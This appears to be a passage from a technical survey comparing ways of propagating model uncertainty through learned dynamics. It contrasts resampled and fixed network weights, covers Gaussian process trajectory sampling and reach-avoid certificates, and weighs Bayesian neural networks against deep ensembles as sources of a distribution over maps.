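Control engineers know this problem from using Gaussian processes to learn a machine's dynamics from data. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose outputs at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. The engineers are uncertain which function describes the machine, and the mathematics is the same as for a network whose seed is unknown.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, point out that established prediction methods often treat successive evaluations of the unknown function as independent. They compare two simple systems,

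xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + noise and xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θₖ + noise,

where θ is one unknown constant and θₖ is a new value at each step from the same normal distribution. The spread of 20,000 simulated trajectories was much smaller for the system with changing θₖ. The equations show how large the difference becomes in the long run. A constant θ moves the resting point of the system to 20θ, so it contributes a standard deviation 20 times that of θ. The changing θₖ contributes only 3.2 times as much as a single θₖ, because successive values partly cancel.

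Hewing and colleagues also describe a case where assuming independence is nearly correct. If the unknown function varies so rapidly that its values at neighbouring inputs are almost unrelated, a trajectory that keeps moving to new states encounters effectively independent noise at each step. Trained networks rarely vary this rapidly.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show that the independence assumption also makes the answer depend on how the engineer divides up time. Their example is the equation

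dx/dt = −ax + B,

where a is a known positive number and B is an unknown constant with mean 0 and variance β. Whatever the starting point, x settles at B/a, so the variance of x in the long run is β/a². Now suppose that the engineer solves the equation exactly over steps of length h but treats B as independent of the current state at the start of each step. The long-run variance becomes

(β/a²) · tanh(ah/2),

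where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when the argument is small. With a = 1, steps of length 1 give 46% of the correct variance, steps of 0.1 give 5%, and steps of 0.01 give 0.5%. Smaller steps normally make a simulation more accurate, but here they make the uncertainty vanish.

A formal semantics should be compositional, so moving a system forward by one second and then by another should give the same result as moving it forward by two seconds. The resampled model breaks this rule whenever B is uncertain, which is a serious defect in a formal meaning. Ridderbusch and colleagues fix this by adding the missing covariance between the current state and B, which starts at zero but grows because B helps determine every later state. They conclude that earlier multi-step predictions have probably underestimated uncertainty, but say that how much needs further study.

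### Redrawing or keeping a network in PETS

The names that researchers in reinforcement learning use for the two schemes come from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their algorithm, PETS, trains five networks to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. Each network learns from its own random resample of the recorded data. To evaluate a planned series of actions, PETS simulates 20 trajectories, which it calls particles, in one of two ways:

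- **TS1:** each particle picks one of the five networks at random at every time step.
- **TS∞:** each particle keeps the same network throughout.

TS1 corresponds to resampled weights and TS∞ to weights held fixed. Chua and colleagues assume that the true dynamics do not change over time and note that TS∞ respects this. TS∞ also lets a planner separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The average variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average predictions is epistemic. This separation is not possible under TS1 because every particle has used a mixture of networks.

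In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen had already criticised an earlier algorithm, PILCO, for ignoring how model uncertainty is correlated over time. Jaggi explains in lecture slides that this causes PILCO to underestimate its uncertainty about later states.

Yet when Chua and colleagues compared several kinds of model and several schemes for propagating uncertainty, the kind of model affected performance more than the scheme did. They used four simulated control tasks, including a running robot and a robot arm. Ensembles of networks that each predict a distribution did best on all tasks except the simplest, while more advanced propagation schemes seemed to give only minor improvements.

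This does not show that the two schemes are interchangeable in a safety argument. Chua and colleagues measured the robot's reward, and PETS ranks plans by expected reward. The two schemes can give the same expected value but very different risks, as in the drift example, where the average position is the same under both. PETS also uses model predictive control, which means it carries out only the first action of a plan, observes the new state and plans again. In the drift example, such a controller would detect the steady movement to one side and could correct for it long before step 16, but a certificate computed in advance gets no such corrections.

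Resampling remains in use for tasks like these. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, train a controller partly on simulated experience from eight networks and use TS1 to pick a network at each step. They then test the controller in the task environment itself, so an error in the simulated spread may slow learning but cannot distort the final score. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent uncertainty partly by switching off random groups of units in a network. They choose a pool of these groups at the start of each episode and draw only from it until the episode ends, because unrestricted redrawing made the predictions unstable.

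### A certificate for resampled weights

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) use a Bayesian neural network for formal certification. The network models a system's dynamics, and its weights have a posterior distribution computed from a prior and the data. Under a reach-avoid requirement, the system must reach a goal region G within N steps and stay in a safe set S until it does. The method calculates a lower bound on the probability that a given controller meets this requirement.

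The exact probability comes from working backwards. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability of success from state x at time k. At the final time N, it is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times it is still 1 in the goal region, and for other safe states

Vₖ(x) = ∫ Vₖ₊₁(x′) · p(x′|x) dx′,

where p(x′|x) is the probability density of the next state under the controller, averaged over the posterior and the noise. Outside both regions Vₖ is 0.

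This recursion needs only one number for each state and time because the process is Markov. Wicker and colleagues state in their Remark 1 that their model draws new weights at every time step instead of keeping them fixed during a trajectory, and that this is common in the literature. If the weights were fixed, the route by which the system reached x would provide evidence about them. The chance of success from x would then also depend on that route, so one number for each state and time would not be enough.

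The integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound as follows:

1. Divide the state space into small regions. At time N, give each region inside the goal the value 1 and every other region the value 0.
2. Go back one step. For each region, sample weights from the posterior and put a small box of similar weights around each sample.
3. Calculate limits on where any state in the region could go under any weights in the box, allowing for most of the possible noise.
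4. Keep the box if every possible destination has at least a chosen value v.
5. Multiply v by the posterior probability of all the boxes kept and by the probability of the noise allowed for. This is the region's new value.
6. Repeat from step 2 until time 0.

The weights that pass the check at one time need not be those that pass at the next. Suppose half the posterior avoids a first obstacle but hits a second, while the other half hits the first but would avoid the second. The recursion multiplies ½ by ½ and gives a 25% chance of success, but no single network in the posterior succeeds. In the drift example, the recursion would give 99.8%, which is correct for a system that draws new dynamics at every step. But the actual system has one set of dynamics, which the engineer doesn't know. For such a system, the certificate is not a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success.

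The experiments involved an object that had to steer around obstacles, with two state variables for position and two for velocity. Wicker and colleagues first certified a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, then used the recursion to choose actions with the highest lower bound. Across three obstacle layouts, the average lower bound over all starting regions rose from about 0.2 to between 0.60 and 0.79. The share of simulated trajectories that met the requirement also rose from about 80% to at least 94%. The method is therefore useful for finding better controllers, even if its probabilities don't apply to a system with fixed dynamics.

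The certificate also depends on the posterior. On one layout, the average bound for the trained controller was 0.212 with one method of approximating the posterior and 0.399 with another that tends to understate uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold only for the posterior they used.

If the engineer cuts each of n state variables into m slices, the method must evaluate about N · mⁿ regions, so halving the width of the slices for four variables multiplies the work by 16. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores.

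### Keeping the function fixed

Simulating an ensemble with weights held fixed takes no extra computation, since each trajectory just keeps using the network it started with. If the posterior is a finite list of networks, certification is also possible in principle, by running the backward recursion separately for each network and averaging the results. In the survival example, the results are 1 and 0.8¹⁰, which average to about 55%. This method requires a separate table of values for each network instead of one shared table.

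Choosing the best controller is harder because the best action may depend on which network is right, and the controller has to infer that from what has happened so far. A recursion that picks one action per state leaves out that inference.

A function drawn from a Gaussian process has no finite list of weights to store, so Hewing and colleagues avoid drawing the whole function. They draw the first step of a trajectory, add it to the data as if they had observed it, draw the second step from the updated process, and so on. Each step is then consistent with all earlier ones, and the trajectories have exactly the distribution they would have if they came from drawing the whole function. The table compares the computation required by this method and three others they discuss.

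| Method | Keeps one function throughout? | How cost grows with the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | No | Linearly |
| Linear approximation with correlations | Approximately | Quadratically |
| Sampled approximate functions | Yes, but the function is approximate | Linearly |
| Exact trajectory sampling | Yes | Cubically |

Doubling the length of a trajectory makes exact sampling take about eight times as much computation. The linear approximation was almost perfect for a constant unknown offset but had significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. Sampled approximate functions, which are weighted sums of fixed basis functions such as cosines, gave results almost indistinguishable from exact sampling. Ten basis functions were enough in the simple examples, but complicated applications typically need hundreds or a few thousand.

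Later work mostly tries to avoid the computation that exact sampling requires. *Exact Inference for Continuous-Time Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2023) calls standard sampling intractable for trajectories because each evaluation depends on all earlier ones. Its method draws a function from the prior as a sum of random waves, then adds a correction that fits it to the data. A simulation can evaluate the resulting explicit function anywhere. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) still lists long horizons as the main difficulty for sampling whole trajectories.

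### Sets of maps and sampled functions

Resampling is much less risky if the model is a set F of maps without probabilities. With fixed weights, the possible states after n steps are those reached by applying a single map from F n times. With resampling, they are those reached by applying any sequence of n maps from F. Using the same map every time is one such sequence, so the resampled set contains every state in the fixed-weight set. A proof that every state in the resampled set is safe therefore also holds for a fixed network.

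In the drift example, the held-fixed set and the resampled set both contain 16 and −16 at step 16, so either one shows the danger that the resampled probability hides. But the resampled set can produce false alarms. After two steps the held-fixed set is {−2, 2}, while the resampled set also contains 0. If an obstacle appeared at 0 after the start, resampling would predict a possible collision that neither map can cause.

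These false alarms can make the sets useless over long horizons. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car making an evasive lane change. A method that assumed the worst case independently at each step produced sets that grew exponentially. The manoeuvre takes 51 steps, but the sets were already extremely conservative after 14 and became too large to compute over longer horizons.

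Prajapat and colleagues instead draw many functions from a Gaussian process, simulate each one without changing it and put a ball around each predicted state. The union of the balls is the set of states that the car might reach. For the guarantee to hold, at least one sampled function must be within a small distance ε of the true function everywhere. If a single sample is that close with probability at least p, the chance that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)ᴹ. Prajapat and colleagues require this to be at most δ/2, which gives

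M ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p).

The other half of δ covers the chance that their bound on p is wrong. A guarantee with 99% probability, where δ is 0.01, requires 528 samples if p is 1% and about 5.3 million if p is one in a million.

The balls have to cover the remaining error ε and any outside disturbance, which the method does propagate step by step in the worst-case way. After k steps their radius is proportional to

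(ε + w̄) · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹),

where w̄ is the largest possible disturbance and L limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two states. A smaller ε gives tighter sets but makes p smaller. For two common types of Gaussian process, the bound on the number of samples grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Prajapat and colleagues computed sets for the car with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, and found that with enough samples the sets were tight enough to keep the car within the track limits.

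The guarantee requires a known limit on how complicated the true function is, but the function need not be a random draw from the Gaussian process. In their examples, Prajapat and colleagues estimated part of p by simulation, so the stated probabilities depend on that estimate.

Easier problems can need fewer samples. For a simulated pendulum, 70 functions gave a 99.9% guarantee. One iteration of the planning calculation took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. The simulated pendulum moves in 15-millisecond steps, so the controller would have to be about seven times faster to run in real time.

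While the controller runs, it discards sampled functions whose predictions conflict too much with the observed motion. This makes its later predictions less conservative without losing the guarantee, since a function close enough to the true one always passes the check. If the weights were resampled at each step, there would be no reason to discard any function, because its error at one step would not be evidence about the next.

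## Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles as sources of the distribution

Nobody can write down the distribution over maps for a real training pipeline, so a formal model that uses this distribution needs an estimate of it. The two main sources are Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles. A Bayesian neural network derives a distribution over weights from a prior and the data, while a deep ensemble is a set of networks trained by the same pipeline with different seeds. The two usually give different distributions over maps, even with the same architecture and data.

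A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₂ comes from a sensor that read 0 throughout data collection. The data determine w₁ closely but contain no information about w₂, because the model always multiplied it by zero. The table gives the distribution of w₂ under three procedures and the resulting spread in predictions if the sensor later reads 3.

| Procedure | Distribution of w₂ | Standard deviation of the prediction at x₂ = 3 |
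|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 | Same as the prior | 3 |
| Training with weight decay | Close to 0 for every seed | About 0 |
| Training without weight decay, from initial values with standard deviation 0.1 | Same as the initial values | 0.3 |

All three distributions are valid. The Bayesian one describes what someone who started with that prior should believe about the right value of w₂. Each of the other two describes the models that a particular pipeline returns.

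### Bayes' rule on weights

The modeller chooses the prior, p(w), before looking at the data. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct answers in the training data:

p(D|w) = p(y₁|x₁, w) · p(y₂|x₂, w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ, w).

Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior,

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) · p(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood raises the probability of weights that fit the data well. Between weights that fit equally well, only the prior makes a difference.

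Each w computes one map, so the posterior over w gives a distribution over maps. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that this distribution matters more than the one over weights, and that the architecture shapes it more than the details of the prior do. When they classified film reviews with three families of prior, accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. But this was an in-distribution test, where the data constrain the answers. In the sensor example, the prior has no effect on familiar inputs and determines the whole spread on unfamiliar ones.

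The Bayesian posterior does not depend on the optimiser, batch size, stopping rule or seed. Two pipelines that differ only in their optimisers therefore have the same posterior, although they may return quite different networks. The posterior is closer to the broad reading of F*, which includes every low-risk map the architecture can express, than to the narrow reading, which includes only the maps the pipeline could return.

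### Sampling and approximating the posterior

Turning the proportionality into actual probabilities requires integrating over millions of weights, which is not feasible. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the usual alternatives into Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples, and variational inference, which solves an optimisation problem.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method based on simulated motion:

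1. Treat the current weights as the position of a particle in a landscape where more probable weights are lower down.
2. Give the particle a random push and calculate where it slides without friction.
3. Accept or reject the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the calculation.
4. Record the current position as a sample and repeat.

The rule in step 3 uses only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the unknown integral cancels. If the process runs long enough, the samples follow the exact posterior, but there is no general way to be sure that a finite run has reached every important region.

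Variational inference instead chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The usual family gives each weight an independent normal distribution. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), this doubles the number of parameters to learn, because each weight needs both a mean and a variance.

The independence assumption can cause the largest errors on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training. The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂, so the two weights have a strong negative correlation in the posterior, say −0.99. The best independent approximation makes the standard deviation of w₁ + w₂ about 1.4 times too large and that of w₁ − w₂ ten times too small. On inputs where x₁ = x₂, predictions depend only on the sum, so the approximation slightly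 overstates their uncertainty. On an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, however, the prediction is w₁ − w₂, and the approximation understates its uncertainty by a factor of ten.

### The HMC study of 2021

Before 2021, researchers mostly judged Bayesian methods for neural networks by how well they predicted, without knowing how close the methods' approximations came to the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to produce a reference for that comparison. They ran three chains for a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept 240 samples from each. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the training images, and the whole run took more than 60 million.

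The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, on ordinary and artificially corrupted test images. Langevin sampling adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights move through the posterior. The agreement columns give the percentage of images that a method labels the same way as HMC. For HMC itself, they give one chain's agreement with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Agreement with HMC, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement with HMC, corrupted (%) |
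|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones it did no better than a single network. This was surprising because people had often recommended Bayesian networks for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answer to each input does not. HMC also had the worst log-likelihood of the methods on the corrupted images. Log-likelihood rewards appropriate uncertainty, so the uncertainty in HMC's predictions did not make up for its errors.

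Within months, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) offered an explanation. The corner pixels of the handwritten digits in MNIST are always black, stored as 0, like the sensor that always read 0. The weights on these "dead pixels" keep their prior distribution, so if noise brightens the corners at test time, each network in the posterior multiplies the noise by random weights. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the same weights towards zero, so the network ignores the noise.

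The argument extends to any linear pattern in the training inputs. Suppose that every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀

for some fixed numbers c. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, with an independent normal prior, there is a matching combination of weights for each first-layer unit whose posterior is the same as its prior. The single most probable setting of the weights makes this combination zero. In their experiments, noise along the directions in which the training images vary least badly damaged the Bayesian network's accuracy, but hardly affected an ordinary network.

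Their remedy is a prior with a small variance in those directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights have the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This made the Bayesian network competitive with deep ensembles on several kinds of corruption, though on images with altered contrast it still did worse than a single ordinary network. The new prior is also a substantive assumption. In the sensor example it would make w₂ almost certainly close to zero, which is helpful if the sensor produces only noise but harmful if a non-zero reading is the sign of a fault.

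The 2021 results are therefore evidence against particular priors on fairly small networks, not Bayesian networks in general. Later work has put more effort into priors on functions, as the results on joint predictions below show. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat HMC as the reference standard and describe the choice of prior as under-examined.

### What a deep ensemble samples

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered a simpler, explicitly non-Bayesian method:

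1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities and a loss that is lowest, on average, when those probabilities are correct. The log loss is one example.
2. Give M networks different random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the full dataset, in its own random order. An optional extra is to train on slightly altered inputs that raise the network's loss.
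4. Average the predicted probabilities:

p(y|x) = (1/M) · Σ p(y|x, wₘ), with the sum over the M networks.

Bagging, an older technique, trains each network on a random resample of the data that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and data order made the networks differ enough without it.

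Steps 2 and 3 draw M independent seeds, so the ensemble members are M independent draws from the distribution of f(T(s, D), ·). This is, by construction, the right distribution for an engineer who wants to know what a fixed pipeline can return. It needs no prior or approximation, and the only error comes from the small number of draws.

The averaging in step 4 loses much of this information. Like the map q, it turns a distribution over maps into a kernel, so anyone who wants the distribution has to keep the members separate. If a developer installs the average, that component is a single map produced by a larger pipeline that uses M seeds. The disagreement among the five members then does not measure how much the component would vary on retraining. To measure that, the developer would have to train several whole ensembles.

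### Bayesian and frequentist readings

Many researchers nevertheless regard a deep ensemble as an approximate posterior. Training with weight decay moves a network towards a peak of the posterior, and networks with different seeds usually reach different peaks. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) writes the approximation as K equal point masses, one for each trained network. The HMC study gives this view some support, since the ensemble's labels matched HMC's more often than variational inference's did.

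There are good reasons to doubt that the match is general. An ensemble gives every member the same weight, however much posterior probability surrounds it. If one loss basin contains 90% of the posterior and another contains 10%, but half of all seeds lead to each, then on average half the ensemble's members will be in the basin with 10%. A peak can also be unrepresentative of the distribution around it, as when weight decay sets w₂ to zero although the posterior allows a wide range of values. HMC produced varied predictions without jumping between isolated peaks, which suggests that a collection of peaks misses much of the variety around and between them.

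Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also stress that Bayesian averaging and ensembles have different purposes. Bayesian averaging assumes that one map in the family is right and concentrates on it as data accumulate. An ensemble combines several maps, which can help when none of them is right.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the success of ensembles without assuming that the members come from a posterior. They measure epistemic uncertainty by

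H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ),

where pₘ is the prediction of network m and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two networks give an answer probabilities of 0 and 1, the result is ln 2, or 0.69. If both give 0.5, it is 0, because they agree that the outcome is uncertain.

Jain and Bates then reweight the training examples at random many times, a form of the bootstrap, and train several seeds on each reweighted dataset to separate the uncertainty due to the data from the uncertainty due to the seed. On CIFAR-10 this required 110 networks. Across four tasks with photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seed. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced most of the part due to the seed, with slopes of 0.83 to 0.94, and ranked test inputs in a similar order.

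Jain and Bates also prove that the bootstrap measure approaches the Bayesian one as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true model and that only one setting of the weights produces it. But a training procedure that reliably found this setting would return almost the same network for every seed. The theorem therefore gives little support to the part of the measure that comes from the seed, which is the larger part in the experiments. Jain and Bates acknowledge that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

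The experiments are still useful for choosing a formal meaning. They indicate that the seed is a major source of variation even when the dataset could have been slightly different, and that an ordinary ensemble, which varies only the seed, omits the variation that comes from the dataset. A manufacturer that collects new data before each retraining would need to vary both the seed and the dataset.

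### When ensemble members barely disagree

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty only if its members give different outputs. This is function-space diversity, as opposed to diversity in the weights, which may be large even when all the networks compute the same map. For numerical predictions, a simple measure at input x is the variance between members,

(1/M) · Σ (μₘ(x) − μ(x))²,

where μₘ(x) is the prediction of member m and μ(x) is the average.

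Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found very little of this diversity in message-passing graph networks, which make predictions about connected things, such as points on a road network, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. In image recognition, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answers than a single network does. The gain for graph networks was below 1% in classification and usually about 5% in numerical prediction. Most of this gain came from slightly more accurate predictions rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

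Averaging an ensemble also improved little on a single network when the test data were less familiar. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on points with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested them on points with tightly connected ones. In one task, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its gain over a single network stayed below 3%. In another, a measure of classification quality fell from 0.617 to 0.474, and the gain stayed below 1%. These gains reflect disagreement only indirectly, but averaging should have helped more if the members had disagreed much more where their errors grew.

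The members did have different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged these weights into one network, that network generally performed worse than a single member. This suggests that the members were in different regions of weight space but computed nearly the same function.

Part of the explanation is that message passing makes predictions smooth. Let e(v) be the difference between one member's prediction at point v and the average over seeds, and suppose that every member fits the labelled points exactly, so that e is zero there. Define the energy of e as

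E(e) = Σ (e(u) − e(v))², with the sum over all pairs of neighbours.

If v is k steps from a labelled point, e(v) is the sum of k differences along the way, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

e(v)² ≤ k · E(e).

For example, if the average energy is 0.01, the standard deviation between members four steps from a labelled point is at most √0.04 = 0.2. Vieira and colleagues prove a related bound on the total variance over all points, which also allows for an imperfect fit. This bound shows that members with smooth predictions can disagree only slightly, but it does not cover the details of training.

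Good uncertainty estimates are possible despite smoothness. On a benchmark of traffic speeds, the ensemble had an average log loss of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same normal distribution everywhere. A Bayesian neural network of the same general type reached 1.32, with nearly the same error in its predicted speeds. However, Vieira and colleagues had scaled a standard prior by a factor of 177.7, so this success may depend on the prior.

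If nearly every seed leads to the same map, an accurate sample should show little disagreement, so for a formal model of the pipeline this is not a defect in the ensemble. The choice between a function and a distribution over maps also matters less in that case. But it would be a mistake to treat agreement as evidence that the map is right. All 100 of the BERT networks fine-tuned by McCoy and colleagues failed on passive sentences, so an ensemble of them would be wrong there without any disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

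### Attempts to restore diversity

Several methods make the members of an ensemble differ more from one another. Anchored ensembles pull each member's weights towards its own random draw from a prior, so that members keep different values for weights the data do not determine. In the sensor example, w₂ would end up with the prior's spread instead of shrinking to zero. Repulsive ensembles penalise members for computing similar functions.

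*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related penalty to a design that needs less computation because its members share all but the last part of the network. Such members tend to converge on the same function. Forcing their weights apart raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.037 to 0.981, out of a maximum of 1, but made their predictions only somewhat more diverse. The paper therefore penalises correlations between the members' internal outputs.

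In one comparison, the penalty raised the variance between predictions from 0.00005 to 0.0093, against 0.0221 for a full deep ensemble. The calibration error fell from 0.135 to 0.090, against 0.035 for the full ensemble. On two stronger image networks, the penalty also improved the ensemble's ability to detect images from a very different collection, compared with forcing only the weights apart. The standard detection score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.892 to 0.912 on one network and from 0.922 to 0.946 on the other.

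These methods can give better warning of unfamiliar inputs, but they change the distribution the ensemble samples from. Penalizing similarity between members changes the training objective, so the members are samples from the new pipeline and don't show how the ordinary one varies with the seed. When members share most of their layers, those layers come from a single training run, so adding more last layers cannot show what a different run would have learned in the rest of the network.

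### Scores on joint predictions

The measures in the HMC study compare predictions one image at a time, so they could not detect errors in how outputs depend on each other. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used artificial problems to test joint predictions, which cover several outputs at once. Each problem has two-dimensional inputs and two classes, and a randomly drawn neural network determines the probability of each class. Because the distribution of these networks is known, exact Bayesian inference would give the best possible average score.

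The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over problems with different amounts of data and noise. Lower values are better.

| Method | Loss for one output | Loss for ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
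| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

For a single network, the loss for ten outputs is roughly ten times the loss for one, as expected from a method that treats the outputs as independent. Deep ensembles and variational inference did hardly any better. The ensemble with prior functions adds a different fixed random network to each member. Training makes each sum fit the data, but away from the data the random networks keep the members' predictions different. Adding these networks improved joint predictions most when there were few training examples.

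Joint scores also predicted the quality of decisions. Osband and colleagues used the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. Methods with a lower joint loss lost much less reward over time, while the loss for single outputs had no significant relation to the reward lost. The ranking by joint loss changed little when the researchers varied the type or size of the networks that generated the problems. Langevin sampling was too slow to include in the decision test.

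A plain ensemble's poor score shows only that it approximated the posterior poorly in these problems. The Testbed did not measure how well the ensemble represented its own training pipeline. The methods that scored well also had an advantage, because the random networks in the problems resembled the ones they used.

Later results support the view that the prior function matters. Wang-Henderson and colleagues compared several versions of an epinet, a small addition to a network that makes it compute a different complete map for each value of a random index. On artificial functions, the versions had similar losses for single outputs, but their performance on joint predictions varied with how well their prior functions suited the problem. The best version had learned its prior function in advance from samples of a Gaussian process.

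They then used epinets to search 46,000 molecules in batches for strong inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that is a common drug target. The version with the pretrained prior matched the best molecule from a simple greedy search in a fifth as many rounds. However, a Gaussian process had supplied the labels for most of the molecules, which favours a prior based on Gaussian processes. On a real collection of small molecules, the reported reduction was up to tenfold.

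### How many networks are enough

Deep ensembles usually have five or ten members, which is enough to improve predictions but not to rule out uncommon behaviour. If five independently seeded networks all pass a safety check, the calculation used for the retraining experiments gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the share of seeds that produce a failing network.

To show that the share of failing seeds, q, is at most some chosen value, a developer can solve (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n, the number of networks that must all pass:

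n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Limit on the share of failing seeds | Networks needed if all pass |
|---|---|
| 45% | 5 or 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the networks fails, the developer needs 473 in total to support the 1% limit. The check can cover many inputs without requiring more networks, as long as a network passes only if it passes on every input. In this respect, a sample of whole networks is more useful than separate failure rates for each input.

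The draws must be independent. Twenty fine-tunings of one pretrained model sample the fine-tuning seed twenty times but the pretraining seed only once, and 32 last layers on one shared network sample the shared part only once. Samples from HMC cannot replace the missing training runs either, because they would bound the posterior probability of failure, not the share of seeds that fail.

### Priors, blind spots, cost and reproducibility

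The two methods have different weaknesses as sources of a formal meaning.

| | Bayesian neural network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| What the distribution describes | Which maps are plausible, given the prior, likelihood and data | Which maps the pipeline returns for different seeds |
| Dependence on a prior | Explicit, and strongest where the data do not determine the answer | No stated prior, but initial weights, optimiser and weight decay have a similar effect |
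| Possible blind spots | Maps that the architecture cannot express or the prior makes very improbable | The same limits of architecture, and any solution that training never reaches |
| Cost | Extremely high for HMC, moderate for variational inference | One full training run per member |
| Reproducibility | The exact posterior is well defined, but approximations to it differ | Anyone with the same pipeline can draw more members, but changing the pipeline can change the distribution |

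The HMC study used 60 million passes through the data. If an ordinary training run takes 300 passes, that many would train 200,000 independently seeded networks. For a large language model, training even the 299 networks needed for a 1% limit is infeasible.

In principle, Bayesian neural networks are easier to reproduce, because the posterior they target does not depend on hardware or on the details of an optimiser. In practice, even the HMC chains differed on corrupted images, where one chain gave the same label as the other two 86% of the time. Bayesian inference is also hard to combine with some common training techniques. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation because randomly altered images do not have a clear likelihood, so their posterior does not correspond to most image pipelines, which do use it.

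### Choices that the data do not settle

A distribution over maps is meant to represent the uncertainty that remains after training, but it depends on choices that the data do not determine. In the sensor example, if the system is unsafe when |w₂| is more than 1, the posterior probability that it is unsafe is 0.09% with a normal prior of standard deviation 0.3 and 32% with a standard deviation of 1. The training data have the same likelihood under both priors, so no amount of similar data can show which is better.

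The modeller could treat the standard deviation as unknown too and give it a prior. But the result would then depend on that second prior, and adding a third would only repeat the problem. Estimating the standard deviation from w₁ or other weights would stop this regress, but it assumes that w₂ resembles those weights, which the modeller cannot confirm from the data.

Other choices cause the same difficulty. Some Bayesian methods raise the posterior to a power greater than 1, which concentrates it on the best-fitting weights. In the HMC study, this improved robustness to noise, but Izmailov and colleagues found little average benefit across other corruptions. The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention because the same variation may count as noise in one model and as ignorance in another that has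 more input features.

Deep ensembles avoid part of this problem. Once the pipeline is fixed, it determines the share of seeds that leads to a given behaviour, and a developer can estimate that share by training more networks. But someone still has to decide what counts as the pipeline, including the distribution of initial weights and whether the data and hardware may vary. In the epidemic example, changing the distribution of starting values changed the distribution of forecasts. The share of seeds that leads to a map is also not the probability that the map is right.

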